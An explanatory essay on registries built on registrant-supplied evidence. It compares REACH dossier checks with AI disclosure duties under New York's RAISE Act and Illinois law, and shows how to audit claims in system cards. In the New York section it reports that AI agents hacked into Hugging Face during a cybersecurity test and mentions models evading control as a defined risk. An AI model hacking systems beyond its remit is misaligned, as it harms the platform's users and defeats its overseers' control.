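# Registrant-supplied evidence in AI model registries and how to audit it

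## What a registry built on the registrant's own evidence is

A product registry is an official list on which a product or its maker must appear, together with the information the maker files to be listed. Some registries hold little more than names and addresses. Others require the registrant, the company that files, to submit a dossier, which is a full set of evidence about the product, and the authority relies on that evidence to let the product onto the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), set up the largest regime of this kind, which covers chemicals. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki runs it. AI developers now face related duties in the EU, New York, California and Illinois, though what they must file differs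 greatly.

One reason to let companies supply their own evidence is that a manufacturer already knows what goes into its product, how it is made and who buys it, while an authority would have to ask for all of this before it could test anything. A second reason is cost. In the recitals, the reasons legislators give at the start of a regulation, the European Union places responsibility for a substance's risks on those who make, import, sell or use it. Makers and importers should therefore produce the data, "if necessary by performing new tests". The amount of work is a third reason. Companies had submitted 20,723 dossiers by the first registration deadline (ECHA, 2011), and no agency could have done the laboratory work behind them. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) accordingly describes industry as responsible for safe use, while regulators carry out spot checks and work on especially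 problematic areas.

The company with the most knowledge also gains from a favourable answer. It can lose a market if the result is bad, and a proper study costs money even when the result is good. Führ, Schenten and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing REACH*, a report for the German Environment Agency, point out that a registrant who leaves out required studies saves the money its law-abiding competitors spent on them, and keeps the right to sell until somebody notices. Even without fraud, someone with a stake in the outcome decides which study to run, which older study to rely on and how to interpret a borderline finding.

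### From tonnage to registration number

Article 6 of the European Union regulation requires any manufacturer or importer of one tonne or more of a substance a year to register it. Polymers and waste are exempt, as are substances to the extent that they are used in medicines or food, which have their own laws. New substances must be registered before production or import begins. For substances already on the market, companies had staggered deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances.

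Registrants must supply more evidence for larger volumes of a substance. Legislators chose volume because it roughly indicates how much people and the environment may be exposed to a chemical, and because a company that sells more of it can better afford to provide the evidence. Four annexes set out the standard data, each adding to the one before.

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the dossier must contain |
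|---|---|
| 1 or more | Annex VII: basic physical, health and environmental data, such as a bacterial test for mutations (for some older substances, only the physical data) |
| 10 or more | Also Annex VIII, such as a 28-day animal study, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | Also proposals for the tests in Annex IX, such as a 90-day animal study |
| 1,000 or more | Also proposals for the tests in Annex X, such as extended studies of reproduction |

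To avoid unnecessary animal testing, a registrant that lacks the data for a test in Annexes IX or X submits a proposal and waits for ECHA's decision before running the test. A high-volume chemical can therefore go on sale before its most demanding tests have started.

Suppose a company makes 40 tonnes a year of brenolate, an invented oily ester, and sells it as an additive for hydraulic fluid. At that volume the company needs the data in Annexes VII and VIII. Its technical dossier gives the company's identity, brenolate's composition with laboratory analyses, how the company makes it, how customers use it, the hazard classification the company has assigned, guidance on safe use and summaries of studies on its properties. The company must also attach a chemical safety report, in which it works out the exposure level below which it expects no harm and, if brenolate is found to be hazardous,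 compares that level with the exposure it expects in each use. ECHA does not routinely receive the full study reports. The company need only possess them lawfully or have permission to refer to them. The dossier also states whether an assessor chosen by the company has reviewed parts of it.

If two other firms also make brenolate, all three must file jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the classification, the study summaries and any testing proposals for the group, while each firm files its own identity, composition and uses. A firm may submit the shared items separately if joining would be disproportionately expensive, if joining would harm it by revealing commercially sensitive information, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data. It must explain which reason applies. Most firms do not submit separately. ECHA's *Third report under Article 117(3) of REACH*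 put the share of substances with a joint registration at 98%. Joint filing reduces animal testing and saves money, but it also means that a whole industry's registrations can rely on the same weak study.

### Replacing a test with an argument

A registrant does not have to run every test on the list. The regulation allows what ECHA calls adaptations, and the two that matter most here are waiving and read-across. Waiving means omitting a required item and giving a reason that the annexes permit, such as that the test is technically impossible on this substance or that nobody comes into contact with it. Read-across means predicting a property of the substance from data on a similar one. Registrants can also use computer models that infer toxicity from molecular structure, or combine several incomplete sources into what the regulation calls weight of evidence.

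The makers of brenolate use both main routes. They waive the 28-day animal study, arguing that machines fill sealed hydraulic systems with the additive and no worker touches it. For the required reproductive screening test, they submit a rat study of a closely related ester with a slightly shorter carbon chain and argue that the body handles the two alike.

Such a dossier would be quite ordinary. In 2020 ECHA found read-across in one of every four cases it counted and waiving in 7.7%. In a more recent summary of ECHA's data by the consultancy CIRS, covering registrations between 2008 and July 2025, adaptations of all kinds accounted for about 36.7% and experimental studies for 31.9%. Companies have a good reason to use adaptations, since the regulation treats tests on vertebrate animals as a last resort and directs companies to look for alternatives. But an argument is harder to check than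 a test result. ECHA's 2020 publication noted that some registrants documented studies poorly or did not sufficiently identify the substances they were comparing, and it found significant deficiencies in the source studies.

### The completeness check

Under Article 5 of the regulation, titled "No data, no market", nobody may manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the market without any registration the regulation requires. To get a registration number, a company must pass the completeness check set out in Article 20. ECHA has three weeks to confirm that the company has submitted every required element and the fee. If something is missing, the agency names it and sets a deadline, and it rejects the registration if the company misses that deadline. Under the same article, the check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data or justifications. A company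 that hears nothing within the three weeks may start production.

What a dossier needs to count as "complete" has been disputed. In the early years ECHA left the check entirely to software, and according to Führ and colleagues, a few letters or digits in each field were enough to pass. Companies could download the same software and run it on their dossier before filing. By March 2011 ECHA had given registration numbers to 20,175 of the dossiers from the first deadline, or 97%. Critics on the agency's management board objected for years that the statute required ECHA to ascertain completeness, which it could not do by accepting random characters. In 2016 ECHA's Board of Appeal agreed with them in a case about charcoal, in which the agency conceded that it had registered a dossier whose text plainly did not meet the requirements.

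Since June 2016, staff have read parts of the dossiers by hand. In 2017 they stopped 4,752 incoming dossiers, about 30% of the total, and asked for improvements to a quarter of those they read. Of the registrants they asked, 95% passed on the second attempt. Führ and colleagues consider the change a substantial improvement. It probably is, though the pass rate alone cannot show how many registrants found better evidence rather than better wording.

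ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) lists what staff now check manually: the substance's identity, reasons for waiving tests, proposals for tests on vertebrates, the chemical safety report, reasons for opting out of a joint submission, and special requirements for very small particles. Read-across, the most common substitute for a test, is not on the list except when it is part of a testing proposal, so it gets less human attention at this stage than waiving, which is rarer. Registrants enter read-across as a study record, in the same part of the dossier as a real test.

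For brenolate, software confirms that the required fields contain entries. Staff confirm that the laboratory analyses are attached, that "no exposure" is a permitted reason for waiving the 28-day study, and that the chemical safety report contains the exposure scenarios supporting the waiver. They do not check whether mechanics top up the fluid by hand, whether the sister ester behaves like brenolate in the body, or whether the summary of the rat study matches the laboratory's report. ECHA then issues the registration number, and the three companies can sell brenolate.

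### Complete, accurate, adequate

Three separate questions apply to any such filing: whether everything required is there (completeness), whether its contents are true (accuracy), and whether the evidence supports the registrant's conclusion (adequacy). *ECHA's results on data quality in REACH* (Ylä-Mononen, 2018), a presentation by the agency's then director of evaluation, similarly lists completeness, compliance with the information requirements and relevance as distinct marks of a good dossier.

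The questions are easiest to apply to a single claim, meaning one checkable statement in a filing. The brenolate dossier claims that the substance does not harm reproduction, and cites the rat study. The entry is complete because the right field contains a study summary and a justification. If the laboratory had recorded smaller litters at the highest dose and the summary left this out, the claim would fail on accuracy. Even with an accurate summary, the study could not support the conclusion if brenolate breaks down in the body into an alcohol that the sister ester never produces.

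The same three questions apply to AI filings, but the evidence is different. In an evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores what it does. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving evaluation results and the developer's assessment of the risks.

Suppose a system card claims that a model cannot give a beginner useful help in growing a dangerous virus, and cites as evidence that it answered 24% of 150 laboratory questions correctly. If the registry asks for a test name, a score and a conclusion on biological risk, the filing is complete. It is inaccurate if the 24% belongs to an earlier version of the model and the one on sale scored 41%. It can also be accurate but inadequate, for example if the testers allowed the model one attempt at each question and no web search, while customers will have search and unlimited attempts.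 The score then describes a weaker set-up than the one people will use. A developer who skips the test because the previous model did badly on it is making a read-across argument and, like the makers of brenolate, needs to explain why the two should behave alike.

The virus example is a capability claim, a claim about what a model can or cannot do. Developers also make safety claims, such as that a risk is low or that a safeguard works, and these usually depend on capability claims. The score must then be adequate evidence for the capability claim, which must in turn be adequate evidence for the claim about risk.

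An authority can judge completeness from the filing and a list of requirements, which is why software could do the job, though badly. To judge accuracy, it needs the original records or a fresh test. To judge adequacy, it needs people who understand the science well enough to argue with the registrant. In principle, they can do much of that work from the filing, provided it describes the test conditions in enough detail. REACH leaves most of this to the later compliance check, in which ECHA examines selected dossiers against the legal requirements and has found that many fall short of them.

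### Registration is not a licence

Under a licensing system, an authority decides before sale whether the evidence is good enough. REACH also has one, called authorisation, for listed substances of very high concern. The European Commission should grant authorisation only if the risks from a use are adequately controlled, or if social and economic reasons justify the use and no suitable alternative exists.

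Registration does not require the authority to judge whether a product is safe. A registration number for brenolate shows that three companies filed the required elements and paid the fee. It is not an official finding of safety. This system allows tens of thousands of dossiers to be registered without an expert committee reviewing each one. The authority evaluates only some of the products, and does so after people have started using them. That delay matters less if the authority can still act when it finds a fault. ECHA can demand a missing study of brenolate while the companies continue selling it, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. But if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, even if the evidence is later found inadequate.

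## How REACH checks dossiers and what the checks have found

Once a substance has a registration number, ECHA may examine the quality of the evidence in its dossier through a compliance check. Staff compare the studies, waivers and read-across arguments with the legal requirements and can order the registrants to supply whatever is missing. ECHA may check all or part of any dossier at any time. The minimum share of dossiers it must check rose from 5% to 20% in 2019, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

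### Selection and examination

ECHA picks most dossiers because it suspects that they lack something important. Its *Evaluation under REACH* (2017) describes how the agency chose dossiers in 2016. Software screened every registration, together with data from outside the EU, for signs of serious hazards such as cancer, and for uses that expose workers, consumers or the environment. Staff then reviewed the results by hand and prioritised substances whose dossiers lacked standard information. They considered almost 290 dossiers and took up about 130, in addition to those of substances that member states planned to evaluate in depth. ECHA put large volumes first, and 173 of the 184 checks it concluded that year concerned registrations of 100 tonnes or more.

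ECHA would probably never check the registrations for brenolate, the invented hydraulic-fluid additive, because each of its makers sells only 40 tonnes a year. By the end of 2017 ECHA had checked 71 of the 5,714 registrations in that volume band, or 1.2%, according to Ylä-Mononen. But if a national authority wanted to evaluate brenolate in depth, ECHA would normally run a compliance check first, so that the national experts had the standard data to work from.

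ECHA staff first check the identity of the substance, because they can't judge a study without knowing what the laboratory tested. Then they turn to the missing tests. ECHA's *How to act in dossier evaluation* (2022), a guide for registrants, sets out what they look for in a read-across argument, which uses results from a similar substance in place of a missing test. Those results must cover the main measurements of the standard test, come from an exposure that lasted about as long or longer, and be good enough for classifying the substance and assessing its risks. Staff also compare the composition and impurities of the two substances.

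The makers of brenolate cannot use the "no exposure" waiver, because their own list of uses includes garages where mechanics top up the fluid by hand. They have also supplied no data to show that the body handles the two esters alike. ECHA has twelve months from the start of the check to close the case or send a draft decision. In this case, it drafts a request for the 28-day study and the reproductive screening test.

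### Comments, agreement and the deadline for data

All three companies receive the draft and have 30 days to comment, preferably together. In 2016, 84% of registrants commented. ECHA works from the dossier as it stood when it sent the draft, and later updates don't count by themselves, so a company that finds a forgotten study in its archive must include it in the comments. If a company stops making the substance at this point, ECHA invalidates its registration and drops the request, but a company that stops after the final decision must still provide the data.

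ECHA next sends the draft, with any changes, to the member states' authorities, who have 30 days to propose amendments. If nobody proposes one, ECHA adopts the decision. Otherwise the case goes to the Member State Committee, and if the committee can't agree unanimously, the European Commission decides. Few cases reach the Commission, and ECHA referred two drafts to it in 2016. National authorities proposed no amendments to 53% of the compliance-check decisions that ECHA adopted that year, and the committee agreed on the rest.

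The durations below combine the guide with ECHA's *Dossier Evaluation* (2023), its formal procedure.

| Step | Time allowed or usual |
|---|---|
| ECHA examines the dossier and sends a draft decision | Up to 12 months |
| Registrants comment | 30 days |
| ECHA considers the comments and notifies member states | Usually 3 to 9 months |
| Member states propose amendments | 30 days |
| If they do, registrants comment on the proposals | 30 days |
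| The Member State Committee seeks agreement | 60 days |
| Registrants may appeal against the final decision | 3 months |
| Registrants agree who will run each test | 90 days, alongside the appeal period |
| Registrants produce the data | Set in each decision, often years |

If ECHA uses its full twelve months and no member state proposes a change, the final decision comes 17 to 23 months after the check opens. A referral to the committee adds two or three months. An appeal to ECHA's Board of Appeal suspends only the requests that the registrant contests.

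The tests can take longer than all of this. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2024), which concerns a real ester, diisopropyl adipate, gave the registrants from 24 May 2024 until 30 August 2027 to submit the missing data. The dossier dated from May 2013, so the deadline falls more than fourteen years after the filing. The check itself does not stop sales in the meantime. An AI registry that copied this sequence would usually receive the missing evidence after the developer had replaced the model.

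When the deadline passes, ECHA examines what the registrants have sent and closes the case if it meets the requirement. Registrants ordered to do a test may instead submit a new argument for not doing it, at their own risk, and ECHA will not comment on that argument before the deadline. If they send something relevant that still falls short, ECHA can draft a new decision, and the rounds of comment and agreement start again. If they send nothing useful, ECHA informs the member state concerned, because only national authorities can enforce the decision.

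### The results year by year

The 2016 figures below come from ECHA's own report. Figures for later years come from summaries of the agency's announcements published by the Food Packaging Forum, CIRS Group (*ECHA has Completed Compliance Checks for 50% more REACH Dossiers in 2019*), the law firm Kennedys (*ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers*), JD Supra, the National Law Review and ChemRadar (*ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, 2026).

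| Year | Checks | Registrations covered | Checks leading to a request for data | Final decisions adopted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 184 | 184 | 168 (91%) | 152 | ECHA |
| 2017 | 222 | 222 | – | – | Food Packaging Forum |
| 2019 | 301 | almost 3,000 | 245 (81%) | – | CIRS Group |
| 2020 | – | – | 88% | – | Kennedys |
| 2021 | 371 | over 2,100 | – | – | Kennedys |
| 2023 | 301 | over 1,750 | – | 251 | JD Supra |
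| 2024 | 313 | almost 2,000 | – | – | National Law Review |
| 2025 | 214 | nearly 1,200 | – | 208 | ChemRadar |

The number of registrations per check rose from one to about ten between 2017 and 2019. Until the end of 2018, ECHA sent most decisions only to the lead registrant of a joint submission. Since January 2019, it has sent them to every registrant required to supply the data, which probably explains most of the increase.

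This affects the best-known measure of ECHA's progress, the cumulative share of registrations checked. By the end of 2017 the agency had checked 1,952 of 42,393 registrations, or 4.6%. The share reached 21% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 23.5% in 2025. At roughly 300 checks a year, it would have reached only about 9% by 2023 if each check had counted as one registration. Counting the registration of every company that receives a decision is defensible, because each of them has to act on it. But the members of a joint submission rely on the same studies, so ECHA has examined far fewer separate bodies of evidence than the 23.5% suggests. An AI registry would face the same choice about how to count checks if several companies sold products built on one model.

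The published totals for substances checked conflict. The National Law Review reports that ECHA checked 15,500 registrations and 3,200 substances between 2009 and 2024, while ChemRadar reports 16,100 registrations and 2,380 substances up to 2025. A running total cannot fall, so the two substance figures must count different things. The 3,200 covers substances at any volume. The 2,380 may cover only substances above 100 tonnes a year that companies registered before 2019, because ChemRadar gives the figure directly after a statement about them, but it does not say so. The registration totals are comparable and rose by only 600 in a year when ECHA's checks covered nearly 1,200 registrations, perhaps because it had checked many of those before.

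### Why nine in ten is not the overall failure rate

ECHA warned in the same report against reading the 91% for 2016 as the share of all registrations with missing data, writing that the result "merely reflects the effectiveness of the screening and selection of dossiers".

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 dossiers, of which 400 have a serious gap. It screens for dossiers likely to have one and picks 100 to check, of which 90 do. Of the 900 it did not pick, 310 (34%) also have a gap. The registry correctly reports a failure rate of 90% for the dossiers it checked, but the rate for all dossiers is 40%. If its screening improves the next year, the reported rate will rise even if the dossiers are no worse. The rise from 81% in 2019 to 88% in 2020 could have come from better screening or from worse dossiers, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

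Dividing the number of decisions in the table by the number of checks also does not give the share of dossiers that failed. In 2025 ECHA concluded 214 checks and adopted 208 decisions, a ratio of 97%, but most final decisions come from drafts that ECHA sent the year before. Some drafts also never become decisions. In 2016 ECHA adopted 152 decisions and dropped 25 drafts, for example because the registrant had supplied relevant data in the meantime.

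A dossier also counts as failing if ECHA requests even one item. In 2016 the agency looked at eight important health and environmental requirements in each of the 147 dossiers that failed a full check. It requested data for 550 of the 1,176 items, or 47%, so the average failing dossier satisfied ECHA on more than half of the eight requirements. Dossiers most often fell short on toxicity to the unborn child (125 of the 147), and ECHA requested no data on carcinogenicity.

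### The German reviews

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), working for the German Environment Agency (UBA), came closer to an overall rate because it chose dossiers by substance volume rather than because it suspected problems. The first review, reported in *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015), covered 1,932 dossiers for substances already on the market at 1,000 tonnes or more a year, all from lead registrants or companies that had registered alone. The reviewers could assess 1,814 of them.

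The screening covered eight items in each dossier, three on human health and five on the environment, with a fixed decision tree for each item. Each item was rated compliant, non-compliant, covered by a testing proposal, or "complex", which meant that the screening could not determine whether it complied. Most complex cases involved read-across or a waiver. A dossier was non-compliant if any one item was.

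Under that rule, 58% of the dossiers were non-compliant, 42% were undecided and exactly one was compliant. If the screening was right, the true failure rate in this group was between 58% and almost 100%. However, most non-compliant dossiers fell short on one or two items, and a rule that requires all eight items to be adequate produces high failure rates even when most of the evidence is good. If each item independently had a 90% chance of being adequate, 57% of dossiers would still fail (1 − 0.9⁸). A system card with dozens of claims would be even more likely to fail under such a rule, so an auditor should report the share of claims that fail as well as the share of documents.

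In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) examined the waivers and adaptations in the same 1,814 dossiers more closely. They reported results separately for each requirement, so their percentages are not shares of dossiers.

| Review | What the percentages count | Adequate | Deficient | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Whole dossiers | 1 of 1,814 | 58% | 42% |
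| Oertel and colleagues | Data sets for one requirement, lowest and highest result | 19–56% | 12–61% | 12–61% |

The second row shows, for instance, that 61% of data sets lacked essential information or needed amendment for the worst-documented requirement, compared with 12% for the best-documented one. The reviewers left so many undecided because some questions lay outside the project and others, such as judging old studies that followed no standard guideline, would have taken too long. In a third part, *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) extended the work to substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes.

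Press accounts often confuse figures for dossiers with figures for requirements. Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*, a software company's blog post, gives 24% as the share of non-compliant dossiers and then quotes the reviewers as finding gaps in at least 46% of dossiers. Both figures can be right only if the 24% is an average over requirements. The post also calls the sample random, but it was not a random sample of all registrations, because these reviews left out low-volume substances, for which the law requires much less data. Up to 2017, 31% of ECHA's own checks on registrations at 1 to 10 tonnes led to a draft decision, compared with 69% at 1,000 tonnes or more.

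### A gap is not a fraud

A failed compliance check means that the evidence does not meet a legal requirement. ECHA's findings rarely indicate whether anyone knowingly filed something false, which would be fraud. Ylä-Mononen gives the main reasons for failure as waivers without a correct justification, adaptations with a faulty justification or too little documentation, and insufficient documentation in general. Springer and colleagues often found that the laboratory had tested a material that did not correspond to the registered substance, or had not followed the appropriate guideline. A company can do all of this openly, and the reviewers could see these problems because the registrants had recorded the details in the dossier.

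The checks are poorly suited to finding lies. Examiners work from the study summaries, which ECHA expects to be detailed enough to assess "without having to refer back to the full study report". If a summary omits that litters were smaller at the highest dose, an examiner who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. The compliance check mainly assesses whether the information is adequate, and it includes a second, better check of completeness. Its results are weak evidence about accuracy, so they cannot show whether fraud is common or rare.

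Some gaps do hide a hazard, though, whether or not the registrant intended it. By the end of 2017, after registrants had supplied the data ECHA's decisions required, the agency had marked 73 substances for possible official hazard classification and 11 for in-depth evaluation.

### Companies that file on their own

Registrants who opt out of a joint submission do especially badly. ChemRadar reports that in 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out, covering 11 substances, and found almost all of them non-compliant. The sample is small and ECHA sought out such cases, so the result does not give a failure rate for all opt-outs.

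The result is still unsurprising. A company may file separately because it has a sound scientific objection to the lead registrant's choice of data, but it may also do so to avoid paying its share of an expensive study, offering a waiver or a computer prediction instead. ECHA began checking more of these dossiers in 2019. If the other registrants already have an adequate study, ECHA can require the company to share it. If nobody has one, ECHA can require a single new test that all of them pay for. The company then ends up paying anyway, but it has had the use of the money for years.

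Something similar might happen in an AI registry if a group of developers agreed on a common test and one of them chose its own. The regulator would then have good reason to read that developer's filing early.

### What happened after the decisions

Most companies eventually sent the data. CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014* gives compliance rates for follow-up cases of 64% in 2013 and 72% in 2014. In 2016 ECHA concluded 355 follow-ups, including some on testing proposals. Registrants had supplied the requested information in 282 of them (79%) without a formal complaint, and in another 37 after national authorities became involved. Of the individual requirements, 92% were now met. These include 201, about a third of the total, that ECHA accepted although the registrant had used an adaptation or departed from a testing or reporting standard.

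ChemRadar reports follow-ups on 241 substances for 2025. It says about 70% of companies had sent the information and the other 30% of cases went to the member states. The split was similar in 2014.

When registrants do not comply, ECHA notifies the member state and invites it to consider enforcement, and national authorities can inspect the company and impose penalties. According to Ylä-Mononen's figures, ECHA issued 47 such notices after compliance checks between 2012 and 2014. By 2018, only 5 of those cases were still open, compared with 18 of the 25 from 2017. National authorities usually got the data, but a company that ignored a decision could expect extra months, and sometimes years, to supply it.

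ECHA has also prompted updates without issuing a decision. In 2016 it wrote to the registrants of 270 substances on its shortlist, warning them that authorities were looking at their substance and inviting them to improve their dossiers. They updated 40% of those dossiers within four months. An update may be trivial, so this doesn't prove the evidence improved, but a letter costs far less than a check. ECHA later told registrants in a presentation that many of them update only after a draft decision or some other prompt, which is consistent with the response to the letters. According to the Food Packaging Forum, ECHA's 2021 report cited a finding that 55% of companies had no system for keeping dossiers up to date, and that 18% were breaching their duty to do so.

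Data quality and late updates were still among the difficulties in ECHA's report for 2021 to 2025, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). ECHA's *Five years on* (2026), a notice about the same report, reports that dossiers have improved but many substances are still waiting for a full evaluation.

### Industry's reply

Chemical companies have accepted part of the criticism. Their European association, Cefic, runs an action plan under which member companies re-evaluate their dossiers and report their progress each year. According to CIRS Group, ECHA welcomed such voluntary plans in its announcement for 2020. But the companies also argue, for three main reasons, that the failure rates make them look more careless than they are.

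One industry argument is that the requirements keep changing. Cefic (2025) reports that companies have had to set priorities among new legal requirements, requests from authorities and a growing number of compliance checks. The German association VCI (2015), replying to the first BfR review, said that the dossiers it covered were filed for the 2010 deadline. ECHA's record partly supports the argument. In 2015 the Commission changed the requirement on reproductive toxicity, and for a time the authorities disagreed about how to run the new study. Member states proposed amendments to 33 of the 50 drafts on the study that ECHA sent them in 2016. A company could hardly have got the design right in 2010. But the law requires registrants to keep their dossiers up to date, and ECHA reported in 2016 that companies had never updated most of theirs.

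Read-across depends on a scientific judgement about whether two substances behave alike, and competent toxicologists can disagree about it. *ECHA compliance checks on REACH dossiers*, an article about substances made of many components, presents cases in which ECHA rejected adaptations and the registrants defended them. Other results also show how hard such questions are. The German reviewers could not reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the dossiers in their first round, and ECHA accepted 201 items with deviations in 2016. A regulator's objection to an argument is therefore weaker evidence of a bad filing than a missing study would be.

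Finally, the companies say they were avoiding animal tests, as the regulation requires. A registrant who orders such a test too readily also breaks the rules. But the rules require a sound justification for every adaptation, and ECHA most often objected that the justification was wrong or missing.

The three points together explain many failures, especially in old dossiers and on the most demanding tests. They do not explain why 70 of the 597 requests in ECHA's final decisions of 2016 concerned a substance's identity and composition, because a manufacturer knows what it makes and can document it properly without animal testing.

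### A registry without evidence

Britain started its own version of REACH after leaving the EU system at the start of 2021. It let companies carry over their EU registrations, and importers who had relied on an EU supplier's registration could simply notify the authorities. Both groups got extra time to submit the data, so the registry opened before the evidence arrived. According to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), most dossiers filed up to the end of 2025 therefore contained little data.

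HSE focused its checks on "novel" substances, those that nobody had registered in the EU before 2021, because their registrants had to supply the full data from the start. The dossiers for other substances contained almost nothing to audit. In 2025 HSE completed 13 checks, 6 of which led to a draft decision, and had another 19 under way.

The transition sensibly spared many companies from having to buy access to studies that the EU already held, since a second copy would have given British consumers little extra protection. But for five years the authorities could use the registry to find out who sold a substance, but seldom whether it was safe. Similarly, a government that opened an AI registry by collecting names first and evidence later would be unable to check developers' claims from the filings until the evidence was due.

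## What AI developers must file, and with whom

New York, Illinois, California, the EU and China all have laws that require some AI developers to file or publish information about their models. Most of these places keep an official list, or soon will. They also require evidence about risk, but usually in a separate document. The system card in the earlier example cites a 24% test score as evidence that a model cannot help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Auditors have to find that claim before they can check it, and where to look depends on the regime.

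### New York's list of companies

The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The section is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act's final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

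Developers file with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

The statement contains the developer's business names, the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices, its owners, and three contact people. A privately held company lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more, which means many of them would have nobody to name. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or the model gets a new owner. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed but leaves out the contact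 details.

These fields don't describe what a model can do or how safe it is. An official can check them against company records, but correct names and addresses don't help anyone judge whether a model could help grow a virus. The section doesn't require developers to name their models, either. Under REACH, companies register substances, so ECHA can pick a substance and open its dossier. But New York's office will have a list of companies, and will have to look elsewhere to find out which models and versions each one offers.

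The office may be able to change this without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules. It could plausibly require each developer to list its current models and link to the evidence on each. Its power to demand test results in the same way is less certain, because the act deals with those elsewhere.

### What New York developers publish and what they send in confidence

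The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the evidence about risk in three other documents.

In its safety framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework covers ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year.

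For each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer publishes a transparency report on its website by the time it releases the model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, a website and a way to get in touch. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

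The third document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. A large developer sends it to the office every three months unless the two agree on another schedule. The office must restrict access to it, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

The developer could include the 24% score in its transparency report. But the act requires only a summary of results, so the developer could probably write that it had tested whether the model helps with biological weapons and found the risk below its threshold, without giving the number. Outsiders could read this claim but would have little to check it against.

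The items in these documents differ in how easily someone could test them:

| What the developer provides | Who can read it | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and owners | The office; the public sees at least which developers have filed | Company records |
| Release date, languages, types of output | Anyone | Use the product |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Anyone | Compare them with the terms of service and advertising |
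| Results of risk assessments | Anyone, in summary and with redactions | Original test records or a new test |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Anyone, in summary and with redactions | Ask the evaluators |
| Practices described in the framework | Anyone, with redactions | Internal records and interviews |
| Risk from internal use | The office and government bodies it shares the summary with | Original records or a test of the unreleased model |

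Redactions are sometimes justified, since a full account of the virus test, for example, might reveal dangerous laboratory knowledge. The act allows developers to redact to protect public safety, trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so a later auditor could ask for it.

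New York has no equivalent of ECHA's completeness check for the framework or the transparency report. Developers publish both on their own websites rather than submitting them to the office. The act requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must send within 72 hours, but does not require it to review the other two documents. Someone will presumably still read them, because the attorney general can seek penalties if either is missing or materially false. EconoTimes reports that she has announced a new unit to enforce the act.

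The confidential quarterly summary is short, but it may cover the most capable models. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so models used only in-house are exempt. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that AI companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity abilities. Most of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released. For such a model, the quarterly summary is the only regular filing on risk. It covers "any assessment" the developer has made, so its value depends on how thoroughly the developer chose to assess the model.

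### Illinois and California

Illinois copied New York's disclosure statement almost word for word, with the same fields. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file the statement with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027 and renew it every year. The agency also publishes a list of developers that have filed.

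DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws, finds them very similar except that Illinois requires an outside audit. Under the Illinois act, developers must register from January 2027 but need a safety framework only from January 2028. The act sets no separate date for transparency reports, so these are presumably due from the start, even though they must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not yet require.

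Britain's chemicals registry also collected names first and left the evidence for later. The delay should do less harm in Illinois, because the same large developers already have to publish frameworks under California's law and will have to under New York's from January 2027. Illinois officials can read those frameworks on the developers' websites in 2027.

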